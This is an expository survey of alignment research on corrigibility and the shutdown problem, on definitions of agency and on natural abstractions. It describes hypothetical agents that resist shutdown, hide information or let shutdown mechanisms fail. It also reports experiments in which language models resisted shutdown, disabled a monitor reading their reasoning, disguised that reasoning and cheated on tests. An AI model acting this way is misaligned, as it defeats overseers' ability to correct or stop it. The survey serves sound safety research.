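Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject the approach of *Discovering Agents*, which they list among several theories that model agents from the outside. They object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain what causes it, and that whether something counts as an agent may vary with the observer's assumptions. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions in the sense that matters for free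 will and moral responsibility. In their view, most theories like that of Kenton and colleagues start at the lowest level and work up, whereas they want to explain the highest.

Ohmura and colleagues' own model has two levels with separate laws. The lower level contains continuous quantities, such as the connection strengths of two neural networks, X and Y. The upper level contains a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation the networks should satisfy, such as XY = YX, which means that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. A feedback process adjusts the connection strengths until the equation holds. The upper level can then replace the equation with another, and the adjustment starts again. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that changes the equations with the "I" that starts an action.

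Their objection about prediction applies better to MEG than to Kenton and colleagues, who look for causes by asking what happens when someone intervenes. Kenton and colleagues do treat the inside of the system as a black box. The objection about observers is correct, but they had already conceded it.

The two-level model seems to have a simple counterexample of its own, a machine with two adjustable filters and a timer. Every hour the timer selects a new equation from a list, and a feedback circuit adjusts the filters until they satisfy it. The timer follows its own law, which doesn't depend on the state of the filters, so the machine appears to meet the formal conditions. Yet few people would say it determines its own actions, let alone hold it responsible for them. The machine also isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the timer would keep going through its list whatever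 effect the filters had.

Ohmura and colleagues argue mainly that the causal definition leaves the origin of actions unexplained, which doesn't show that it misclassifies particular systems. They want a concept that can support moral responsibility, while Kenton and colleagues want one that reveals what a trained system has an incentive to control. A theory could succeed at either task and be useless for the other, so their rejection is little evidence of how well the causal definition fits its own target.

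## Corrigibility as a list of requirements

Researchers defining goals and agency started with a formula, and critics then looked for cases it got wrong. Research on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction, started instead with *requirements*, the properties that any acceptable design must have. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) listed these requirements and then tested formulas against them.

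The paper "Corrigibility" starts from the observation that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist correction. A system that maximizes a utility function will usually score higher on it if nobody switches the system off or changes the function. The paper defines a corrigible system by four requirements. The system must tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving them, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new agents.

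"Corrigibility" uses an agent with a shutdown button as an example that can be studied mathematically. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which is a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals. They want to turn it into a utility function U that meets at least five requirements.

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
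2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The third requirement is needed because a system that has an incentive to be shut down, but can't reach its own button, might deliberately do something harmful so that people press it.

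Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never looks for ways to mislead people, so they rejected the obvious approach of adding penalties to U_N for deception, blocking the button, and so on. An agent with those penalties would still gain from misleading people, so it would look for ways to do it that the wording of the penalties doesn't cover.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

The simplest candidate for U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S, a utility function that rewards shutdown, if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from normal operation. If shutting down gives it 0, it has an incentive to keep people away from the button. If shutting down gives it 20, it has an incentive to get the button pressed. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but one of them returns when the utility the agent expects from normal operation changes.

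*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes adjusting an AI's reward as its prospects change. Armstrong imagined a person watching an AI and holding a detonator that could blow it up. An AI that planned to turn on its makers would first take control of the detonator. If it valued being blown up exactly as highly as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and the person could still stop it.

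Soares and colleagues studied a version for the shutdown button. Let *a* be the agent's first action. If someone then presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects under U_S. The agent's expected utility is then the same with or without a button press, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of one. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because f is fixed by then and can't affect the choice between stopping and carrying on.

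The proposal fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent runs a machine, and the wire that lets the button stop the machine is wearing out. Replacing the wire would reduce U_N by 0.01. If the wire breaks, people can still press the button but the machine keeps running, an outcome with a value of −1,000 under U_S.

| First action | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Adjustment f | Total after a press |
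|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the wire | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Let it break | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent lets the wire break. It then gets 10 instead of 9.99 whatever people do, because the adjustment offsets the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent gains and however bad the result is under U_S. In their example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery won't put any effort into making the machinery obey the button.

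The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which breaks the third requirement. Suppose U_N is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Armstrong had recommended triggering the button with something like a quantum measurement, which no arm could influence. The fault seems to have arisen when a person's decision replaced the chance event, though people need a button they can press when they choose.

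### What a failed proposal is worth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, told the funder in 2016 that even failed proposals count as conceptual progress, and he used Armstrong's as his example. In the email, which Soares published with his comments on the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that the original proposal "completely failed to work" but still got people past the joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the off switch, and showed them a definite open problem. He thought that anyone who knew how the simple idea failed would know not to rely on it, and that most of the benefit of such work comes from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they are open.

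Yudkowsky was telling a possible funder about the kind of work his own institute produces, and on a loose reading of his standard, almost any failure would count as progress. A reviewer can reasonably credit a failed proposal if it identifies a problem that others can use to reject designs, and if the reason it failed helps someone develop a better proposal.

Armstrong's report does well on the first count. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, credits the report with inventing the problem without solving it. It traces the failure to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which gives the agent a larger bonus for making shutdown worse. The article also describes a variant that gives shutdown a fixed weight of 25%, whatever the real chance of a button press. This variant has the same fault as in the example of the coin and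 the arm. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, the agent would commit itself to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, and would then act as though a hit had become less likely.

On the second count, the best evidence is *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016. An agent of this kind imagines that some outside force sets the button, and maximizes

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

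where "do" marks an intervention that the agent's own actions can't affect. Replacing the wire now scores 9.99 + 0, and letting it break scores 10 − 1,000, so the agent replaces it. The arm gains nothing, because the coin is as likely to land tails in the imagined world without a press. The repair isn't complete. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that a causally indifferent agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed, and Arbital's article suspects that ignoring real correlations with the button could make the agent misjudge the world.

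The list was also useful. A reviewer who asked only whether the agent lets people turn it off would have accepted utility indifference, but the fourth requirement exposed the broken wire.

### How later papers changed the list

Carey and Everitt replaced the list with a property they call *shutdown instructability*. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the shutdown problem for decision theorists. Two later papers, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) and Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026, first appeared in October 2025), offer designs along with their definitions. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the problem to examine arguments that AI threatens human survival.

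| Version | 1. Shut down when told | 2. Don't prevent it | 3. Don't cause it | 4. Created agents obey too | 5. Otherwise do the task | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and Everitt | Strengthened: certain, for any request | Weakened: the person must still ask for shutdown when they should | Removed | Kept, as part of 1 | Removed | Shutdown must do no harm on average |
| Thornley | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | Weakened: pursue goals "competently" | Nothing |
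| Nayebi | Weakened: the model's rules already guarantee it | Strengthened: no gradual loss of control | Kept | Kept, in the version with many steps | Weakened: the task comes last | Rewards for truthfulness and low impact |
| Hudson | Weakened to having no incentive to resist, but extended to every change of goal | Kept | Kept | Removed, then restored in a second definition | Removed from the definition; a theorem covers it | Separate definitions of accepting interruption and not tampering with one's goal |
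| Thorstad | Weakened: only in stated circumstances; a request replaces the button | Weakened: only in those circumstances | Removed | Removed | Weakened: pursue goals "competently" | Nothing |

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might talk someone out of ending the conversation or open a new window after they have ended it. An agent must satisfy three conditions to be shutdown instructable.

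- *Obedience*: if the person requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1. This covers requests that the person would never make in practice.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to be better off with the agent stopped. The agent has to ensure that this is so.
- *Caution*: if the agent were shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level. This prevents an agent from making itself indispensable.

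The proof that such an agent benefits the person is short. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. So the result is, on average, at least as good as always stopping, which is worth at least 0 by the third condition. Obedience also rules out the broken wire, because pressing the button would not stop the machine if the wire were broken.

The definition does not require the agent to do anything useful. An agent that immediately switches itself off and stays off meets all three conditions, provided that being off does no harm. Carey and Everitt deliberately allow agents that shut down too often, and their algorithm adds a task objective for the agent to maximize while meeting the three conditions.

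A more serious counterexample concerns honesty. Suppose an agent's plan is worth +1 to its user nine times in ten and −5 otherwise, while shutdown is worth 0. A warning light shows which case has come up, but the agent always covers it. The plan is worth 0.4 on average, so a user who can't see the light has no reason to request shutdown and counts as vigilant. If the user could see the light, they would stop the agent one time in ten and get 0.9 on average. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't withhold information to avoid shutdown, but this one does. Their theorem still holds, since 0.4 is more than 0. They acknowledge other gaps. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good.

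The main difficulty with these requirements is that vigilance and caution refer to what is really good for the person. Designers who could write that down as a formula could tell the agent to maximize it, but corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in such formulas. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves. They answer that the definition gives other methods a target, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits or techniques that favour reversible actions. That is a good defence of the definition, but not of their algorithm, which takes the value-laden conditions as inputs.

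### From a button to a request

Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. According to Thorstad, Thornley proves from six assumptions that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will press the button if it prefers the outcome it expects after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

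Thornley's proposed solution is an agent with no preferences between histories of different lengths, so that it won't give anything up to run for longer. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained such agents to collect coins in small grids where pressing a button prolongs the game. The agents chose between short and long games at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

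Thorstad objects that the agent can get the maximum score for usefulness while collecting far fewer coins than an ordinary agent. If a short game allows 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent takes 100, whereas this one averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. How serious the objection is depends on what prolongs the game. An agent that gives up coins because it won't resist its own shutdown is doing what its designers asked, but one that also declines to recharge its battery would be a poor worker. Hudson adds that the approach can give too much weight to a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command.

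Thorstad also criticizes the theorem, arguing that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares at all about people's wishes might comply even though it would otherwise rather continue. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told. However, a request changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent treats it as evidence about something it values. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would want to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

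This concern with requests helps explain Thorstad's new list. An agent should shut down on request in circumstances C, shouldn't try to prevent requests in C, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. For arguments about human survival, C covers cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Referring to requests instead of a shutdown button makes the requirement easier to test on language models. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 0–2% in two of them and 72% in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

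The scope of C can be chosen freely, and if C is empty, every competent system qualifies. Thorstad's choice suits the argument being examined, but it would be hard to use in a design because people may not know beforehand which actions lead to catastrophe. An agent that obeys only when it agrees that disaster is near could meet the requirement if it were infallible, but it would be dangerous if it could make mistakes.

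Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because it might be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it before a catastrophe. That reason doesn't cover an agent that threatens people into pressing the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) goes further and defends giving AI the goal of being shut down. It argues that manipulation is not so serious a problem, partly because an agent with access to its own off-button would simply press it, but the worry remains for an agent without access.

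### Five rewards in order of priority

Nayebi's agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the agent off. It has five separate reward signals, called "heads".

1. *Deference* is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access* is 0 if the action leaves the off-switch as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
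3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* is a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. *Task reward* is the ordinary reward, which lies between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five heads, with weights chosen so that safety outweighs the task. If B = 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, waiting gains the agent 14 and acting gains it at most 13 (8 from truthfulness, 3 from low impact and 2 from the task), so it always waits. The fourth requirement of 2015 holds because designers make every new agent inherit the same five heads. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one altered by an attacker, will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

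The sum of 13 leaves out switch access because that head is always 0 in Nayebi's formula as written. The formula counts a switch as working if a person's command to turn off leads to an "agent-off" state, but it defines the agent-off states to include every state that such a command leads to, so even the switch with the broken wire counts as working. This is trivialization by a careless definition, and Nayebi could fix it by defining "off" independently. Waiting might then sometimes lower the agent's score on switch access, so the first weight would have to exceed 9 in the example.

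Truthfulness is also weaker than the 2015 ban on manipulation, because the truthfulness head gives the maximum score to silence and to true sentences chosen to mislead. Once the agent has to wait, choosing what to tell the person is the main way it can still raise its task reward. If that reward is flawed, the agent has an incentive to mention only the facts that will win approval.

The design leaves all five signals to learning. Nayebi suggests, for instance, testing truthfulness with question sets and taking the task reward from human or AI feedback. In the one-step case, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the model error. With the weights above and the most favourable value of another constant in the theorem, this bound is about 9% for a model error of 0.01. It holds only if the error stays that small in every possible situation, the same demanding condition that applied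 to Wentworth's harmless proxies.

For longer tasks the theorem covers very little. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much as one now. Each safety margin has to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by B. One margin can't be larger than the fourth weight, and W is more than four times that weight. The condition therefore requires γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives little weight to rewards after its next step. Nayebi proposes widening the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, but wider gaps also increase W, so this can't remove the limit. The theorem's separate guarantee that people benefit requires the expected task reward at every safe step to be at least B, its maximum value, and even then allows no error.

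Nayebi describes the remaining problems as ordinary ones of data coverage, testing and calibration. That may be true of the individual heads, but more data won't change the limit on γ.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's construction starts from almost any goal and lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, which sounds dangerous. An update is a change to the agent's goal that people send through an approved channel, and shutdown counts as one. For each possible action, the agent predicts how well it would achieve its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. It receives this prediction as an immediate reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward.

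Suppose an agent crosses a grid to reach a target worth 10. On the direct route, a shutdown request arrives half the time. A detour that reduces its reward by 1 lets the agent disable such requests. The bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing updates | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting updates | 5 | 10.1 |
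| Detour, refusing updates | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accepting updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent has a reason to refuse shutdown. If the designers only banned refusal, the agent would take the detour. After the transformation, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown on the way.

Hudson says that this meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements from 2015, and that an extension meets the fourth. The agent has no reason to build an arm that presses the button after tails. It calculates as though it would refuse the resulting shutdown, and pressing the button wouldn't change the coin from tails. The proofs assume that the original goal doesn't include its own survival and that an action has the same consequences whichever goal led to it. Disabling the update channel must also leave the agent worse off, or the agent might disable it by chance.

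The agent still lets the worn wire break. To an agent that refuses updates, replacing the wire is worth 9.99 and neglecting it is worth 10, and the bonus for accepting updates is the same either way. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block shutdown as an unintended side effect and recommends combining the transformation with methods that encourage cautious actions.

There is also a counterexample to the formal definition, which calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it will survive updates never changes which actions are best. If an agent gets an immediate point for refusing each update and cares about nothing else, refusing is best with or without the guarantee, so its goal counts as corrigible. Hudson's first step, which pays the agent immediately for whatever served the original goal, has the same fault. Hudson notes that this step still rewards the agent for preserving its goal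 and then fixes the design, but both versions satisfy the definition, so the final design is better than the definition requires.

In practice, a neural network called a critic has to learn the predictions, and the incentives depend on how accurate its estimates are. The critic must estimate what refusing would achieve even though training teaches the agent to accept. Hudson suggests that early in training, accepting should take effect only some of the time, so that the critic sees both cases.

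Hudson tested the transformation in grids, where agents usually behaved as intended, and then on three language models given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as the original goal encouraged. The experiment could have failed, so it is evidence that models can follow such a goal when the prompt states it, but it doesn't show that training would instil the goal.

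### Learning about the concept or moving the target

Soares and colleagues expected the list to change. They weren't sure what corrigible behaviour involves, and their theorem shows that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the button can't spend even 0.01 on keeping the button working, so anyone who wants the fourth requirement has to weaken the fifth. Soares and colleagues didn't know how much the agent should spend. Letting it spend without limit is also wrong, because it might use up valuable resources checking the wire again and again. Weakening the fifth requirement therefore reflects something researchers learned about the concept.

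Removing a requirement is easier to defend if something else provides the same protection. Carey and Everitt dropped the ban on causing shutdown, but their caution condition counts any harm the agent does before it stops. An agent that wrecks a laboratory so that people will switch it off could fail that condition. Thorstad removed the same ban without replacing it. This omission matters little for assessing an argument about catastrophe, but an engineer who used Thorstad's list as a specification would lose a protection that the 2015 paper included for good reason.

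Hudson's treatment of created agents comes closer to changing the requirement to fit the theorem. The extended design subtracts a large penalty whenever the agent creates another agent that isn't corrigible, and Hudson then proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. But the theorem measures performance by the goal with the penalty already included. Suppose a helper that isn't corrigible would raise the original goal's value from 10 to 12. The extended agent does without the helper and gets 10, which doesn't count as a loss under the theorem's measure. Giving up those 2 points may be right, but it is part of the performance lost to meet the fourth requirement, and Soares and colleagues had asked how large that loss should be.

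The 2015 list has one advantage over its successors as a standard for judging designs. It was published with no design that satisfied it, so its requirements can't have been chosen to make a theorem true.

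## Abstraction as information shared across parts of a system

John Wentworth, the main author of research on abstraction, has replaced his own definition several times while trying to capture the same idea. Work on corrigibility, by contrast, passed from one group to another, and the requirements changed as it did.

A summary can leave out nearly everything about a system and still support good predictions. Anyone who knows a gas's temperature, volume and number of particles can predict its pressure without knowing where any particle is. Wentworth thinks alignment needs a theory of such summaries because people value things like music and apples, and a formal account of human values has to specify these things without listing atoms. He also hopes that people and AI systems form many of the same concepts, which would make those concepts easier to find inside a network.

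### Which questions should a summary answer?

Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* (2019) starts with a detailed model of a system and a set of questions about it. An abstraction keeps exactly the information that affects the answers and drops the rest. People use a street map to find routes and distances, so it can leave out potholes and power lines.

Wentworth pointed out in the same post that this definition, too, can be trivialized. Someone can write any summary first and then choose questions it answers, so a list of every third pothole would count as an abstraction of New York. He proposed looking for *natural* abstractions, which are summaries that answer a large range of questions because those questions all need roughly the same information.

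One reader doubted that this removes the choice. In the reader's example, a stretch of DNA is "ana" if MD5, a standard scrambling function, turns it into a prime number. The concept is useless to nearly everyone, but useful to someone who wants to make as much ana DNA as possible. Wentworth agreed that the best summary depends on one's goals, but thought this mattered less than it seemed, because writing DNA as a string of four letters serves far more goals than the scrambled number does. That is a fair answer if naturalness is a matter of degree.

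Another reader asked whether an abstraction must also make the questions easier to answer. Suppose someone writes a good summary, encrypts it, and makes the key the solution to a problem that is too hard to solve in practice. The encrypted version contains the same information, so it satisfies the definition, although nobody could use it. Wentworth answered that he had assumed unlimited computing power. He expected that a version of probability theory with computational limits, such as logical induction, would give a similar concept that excludes the encrypted summary. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information makes this plausible, since it adds computational limits to mutual information. But Wentworth left that work for later, and the reader's counterexample also applies to the definitions that followed.

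### From distance to redundancy

In 2020 Wentworth replaced the chosen questions with distance. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. The exact voltages in the processor have no bearing on what appears on the screen, except through the numbers they represent. Let X be some part of a system and let F be everything far from it. A summary f(X) is an abstraction if

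P(F | X) = P(F | f(X)),

which means that someone who knows the summary predicts distant things as well as someone who knows every detail. For an astronomer predicting the sun's path, the summary of another star is its mass and the position of its centre.

This definition needs a rule for what counts as near. A reader noted that it also has to deal with leaks, and mentioned "row hammer", an attack on computer memory in which a program reads one row of a chip repeatedly until the electrical disturbance changes data in the next row. Charges that programmers normally ignore then matter. An abstraction that holds under ordinary use can therefore fail under optimization pressure, which is the test Wentworth applies to other people's definitions.

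Wentworth's main result about distance is the *telephone theorem*, named after the children's game. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes along a line of people, and each person gets it wrong with probability 0.1. The tenth person has the right message only 55% of the time, and the fiftieth does almost no better than guessing. In an endless line, only information that people pass on perfectly survives. The theorem covers any chain in which each stage depends only on the stage before it. As the chain gets longer, the part of each stage that helps predict the start settles to a fixed quantity. He took this to mean that information is either conserved perfectly or lost completely in the long run.

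But different chains through the same system can give different summaries, so Wentworth's next definition replaced distance with redundancy. The speed of a spinning gear is redundant because many different small patches of the gear would each be enough to estimate it, while the motion of a single atom is available in only one place.

To make this exact, he imagined a procedure called resampling, which discards the value of one variable and draws a replacement using its probabilities given the others. This repeats indefinitely with different variables. The redundant information is whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones. If the variables are a coin flip and a perfect written record of it, each determines the other, so the information lasts forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, almost no information is left after 100 replacements.

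Wentworth also proposed defining an abstraction as the smallest latent variable (a variable inferred from observations) that makes all the observed variables independent of one another once its value is known. He argued that this variable and the summaries in his distance-based definition both contain only redundant information. Such agreement counts in a definition's favour, but here the argument for it relied on proof sketches.

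### Nine claims and two proofs

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed the whole programme in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), after checking their understanding with Wentworth. They separated two hypotheses that people often confused. The *Universality Hypothesis* is that many systems learning about the world end up with similar abstractions. The *Redundant Information Hypothesis* is that redundant information gives the right mathematical description of those abstractions. They also broke the programme into nine claims.

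1. Good summaries exist that are much smaller than the systems they describe.
2. Most learning systems draw their abstractions from one small pool of information.
3. The abstractions they use are roughly discrete.
4. General-purpose systems can learn all of them.
5. Humans and machine learning models both use them.
6. They are all functions of redundant information.
7. Resampling or the smallest latent variable defines redundant information correctly.
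8. Most information in the universe is not redundant.
9. Information usually fails to spread because interactions are local, noisy and chaotic.

The claim about discreteness was easy to overlook. A learner could track a gear's speed, its temperature, or any mixture of the two, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. If every mixture were equally good, two learners would have no particular reason to choose the same concepts.

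The existing evidence on universality was mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, but Jenner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chan and others in which networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

Chan wrote a full proof of the telephone theorem, and Lang wrote one for Wentworth's generalized version of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The original Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem concerns cases where a few numbers summarize any amount of data. For example, if measurements follow a bell curve, their sum and the sum of their squares contain all the information in the data about the curve's centre and width. Roughly, the generalized theorem shows that if a system with few direct connections has such a short summary, most of its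 variables follow a convenient family of distributions that includes the bell curve.

Wentworth had hoped to connect this theorem to redundancy. He told the reviewers that his proof of the connection was wrong and that he now thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false. The reviewers did not formalize the claims about resampling and the smallest latent variable, which still had only rough proof sketches.

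### What Wentworth conceded

The reviewers' most basic objection was that several of the nine claims lacked a supporting theorem. No result implied universality or discreteness, and none showed that the summaries were small. Wentworth had written that the existence of small summaries for distant effects was "now basically proven", but noted that he hadn't addressed their size. The reviewers answered that size was the whole point of the claim. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from experience with physics that there would be few exactly conserved quantities.

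He also agreed that the theorems were about infinite limits, whereas useful abstractions are finite. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, but noise erases all information about that speed long before it could reach another galaxy. He later said the finite case was harder than he had expected. He also accepted that the theory ignored how a system represents its abstractions, which is another form of the encrypted summary problem. Two minds don't share a concept in any useful sense if one stores it only in a scrambled form it can't decode.

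They disagreed over the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. Either particle's position then shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its average position and the gap between the particles. Only the average shows which side the particles are on, so the redundancy has disappeared although the system is the same.

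Wentworth replied that some descriptions are more natural physically because influences travel through space from each place to its neighbours, so a variable that mixes distant places is unnatural. Jenner answered that an average position mixes many places and is still a reasonable variable to use. A physicist in the discussion reported that people who study how quantum states split into branches face the same difficulty, and that several of them also rely on locality to choose their variables. This gives Wentworth's reply some support, but he only intended to restrict the choice of variables and had no theorem showing that the restriction works.

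The reviewers also asked for more precise statements. Vague claims are harder to refute because a critic has to address every possible reading instead of finding a single counterexample. Wentworth answered that researchers should add formality only when they have found the right formality, and that academics often add the wrong kind to make their work easier to defend. Adam Shimi's warning about hurried formulas supports this view. But waiting places a burden on everyone else. Wentworth had left some subtleties about limits for a mathematician to clean up later, and nobody fully formalized either of the two main theorems for about a year and a half, until the reviewers did.

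Jenner and colleagues found Wentworth's alignment reasons for studying abstraction plausible but doubted that his theory was the quickest way to act on them, because researchers can already look inside networks to see whether they learn human concepts. Wentworth described universality as mainly an empirical claim, yet after three years there had been no major experiment. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, and that he had done some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits.

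Jenner and colleagues discuss the hope that, if "agency" and "optimizer" are themselves natural abstractions, a theory of natural abstractions could test any proposed definition of them, much as the rules of proof test a theorem. They thought this would be extremely valuable but unlikely to work, partly because agency seems more like a mathematical concept than a physical one such as "tree". The theory does not yet cover mathematical concepts.

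### Two trades and a finite number of windows

Nate Soares of MIRI published a separate review later that month. He had wanted a theory like this himself and had questioned Wentworth at length. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought the mathematics didn't support Wentworth's claims about it.

Soares tested the resampling theorem by asking what it implies about windows. He tried a counterexample that used the same variable repeatedly, and Wentworth answered that the variables must all be different, which meant the theorem needed infinitely many. Soares then found a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones, so the theorem might not hold even approximately for a large finite number of variables. He objected that the theorem therefore revealed nothing about windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

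Some finite systems preserve information for a while. In an example of Wentworth's, 10,000 people measure the same stick. After 50 rounds of resampling, the estimated length has drifted by about a tenth of one person's typical error, and after 5,000 rounds by about the full error. The information fades slowly when there are many measurements, but none is left at the end, so a definition based on what remains would not capture it.

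Soares also thought it might be circular to define "window" as whatever one could work out about a window from all the others, since someone must already know which objects are windows. He argued that the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes that a short summary of the evidence exists, which is what most needs explaining. Wentworth conceded that he had been confusing this summary with the quantity it is evidence about, and said this left a great big gap in his theorems.

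*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which Soares wrote from memory of a real conversation, shows his method in more detail. It discusses a different claim of Wentworth's, that a group of agents doesn't generally act like a single agent because it passes up certain gains. For example, someone offers a market two trades. In one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so the market misses a gain of 2 peppers with no net loss of mushrooms.

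In this form, it is easy to see that Wentworth's argument mistakenly assumed Alice and Bob can't make side deals. They could accept both trades, and Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving both better off. Wentworth called this something of an update and instead made the weaker claim that many real systems, such as bacteria and financial markets, do pass up such gains.

Soares had made the same point several times in general terms without getting it across. Asking for the smallest example worked better because both of them then had to state who could do what, which revealed the missing assumption. The questions about windows revealed the need for infinitely many variables in the same way. The dialogue is limited as evidence because the critic wrote both parts, including the examples in Wentworth's, though Wentworth said it never importantly misrepresented his views. A reviewer can use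 the method on any definition with less work than a proof takes, but only if the author is willing to answer.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, drop the resampling and the infinite limits. They take two or more observed parts of the world, X₁, X₂ and so on, and call a latent variable Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: the parts are independent given Λ. For two parts, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
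- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In terms of entropy, H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every part.

Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the parts have in common, and redundancy prevents it from containing anything else. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any large enough chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide almost no further information about the details of another far away.

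A biased coin illustrates the conditions. Suppose its probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Let X₁ be the first ten flips, X₂ the next ten, and Λ the bias. Mediation holds exactly, because once the bias is known, the first ten flips don't help predict the next ten.

Redundancy holds approximately. We can guess the bias from ten flips by checking whether most are heads. If the bias is 0.9, the chance of four heads or fewer is 0.00015, and the chance of exactly five is 0.0015. Guessing at random in a tie gives an error rate of 0.00015 + 0.00074, or about 0.0009. The remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁), is about 0.0027 bits, compared with 1 bit before any flips.

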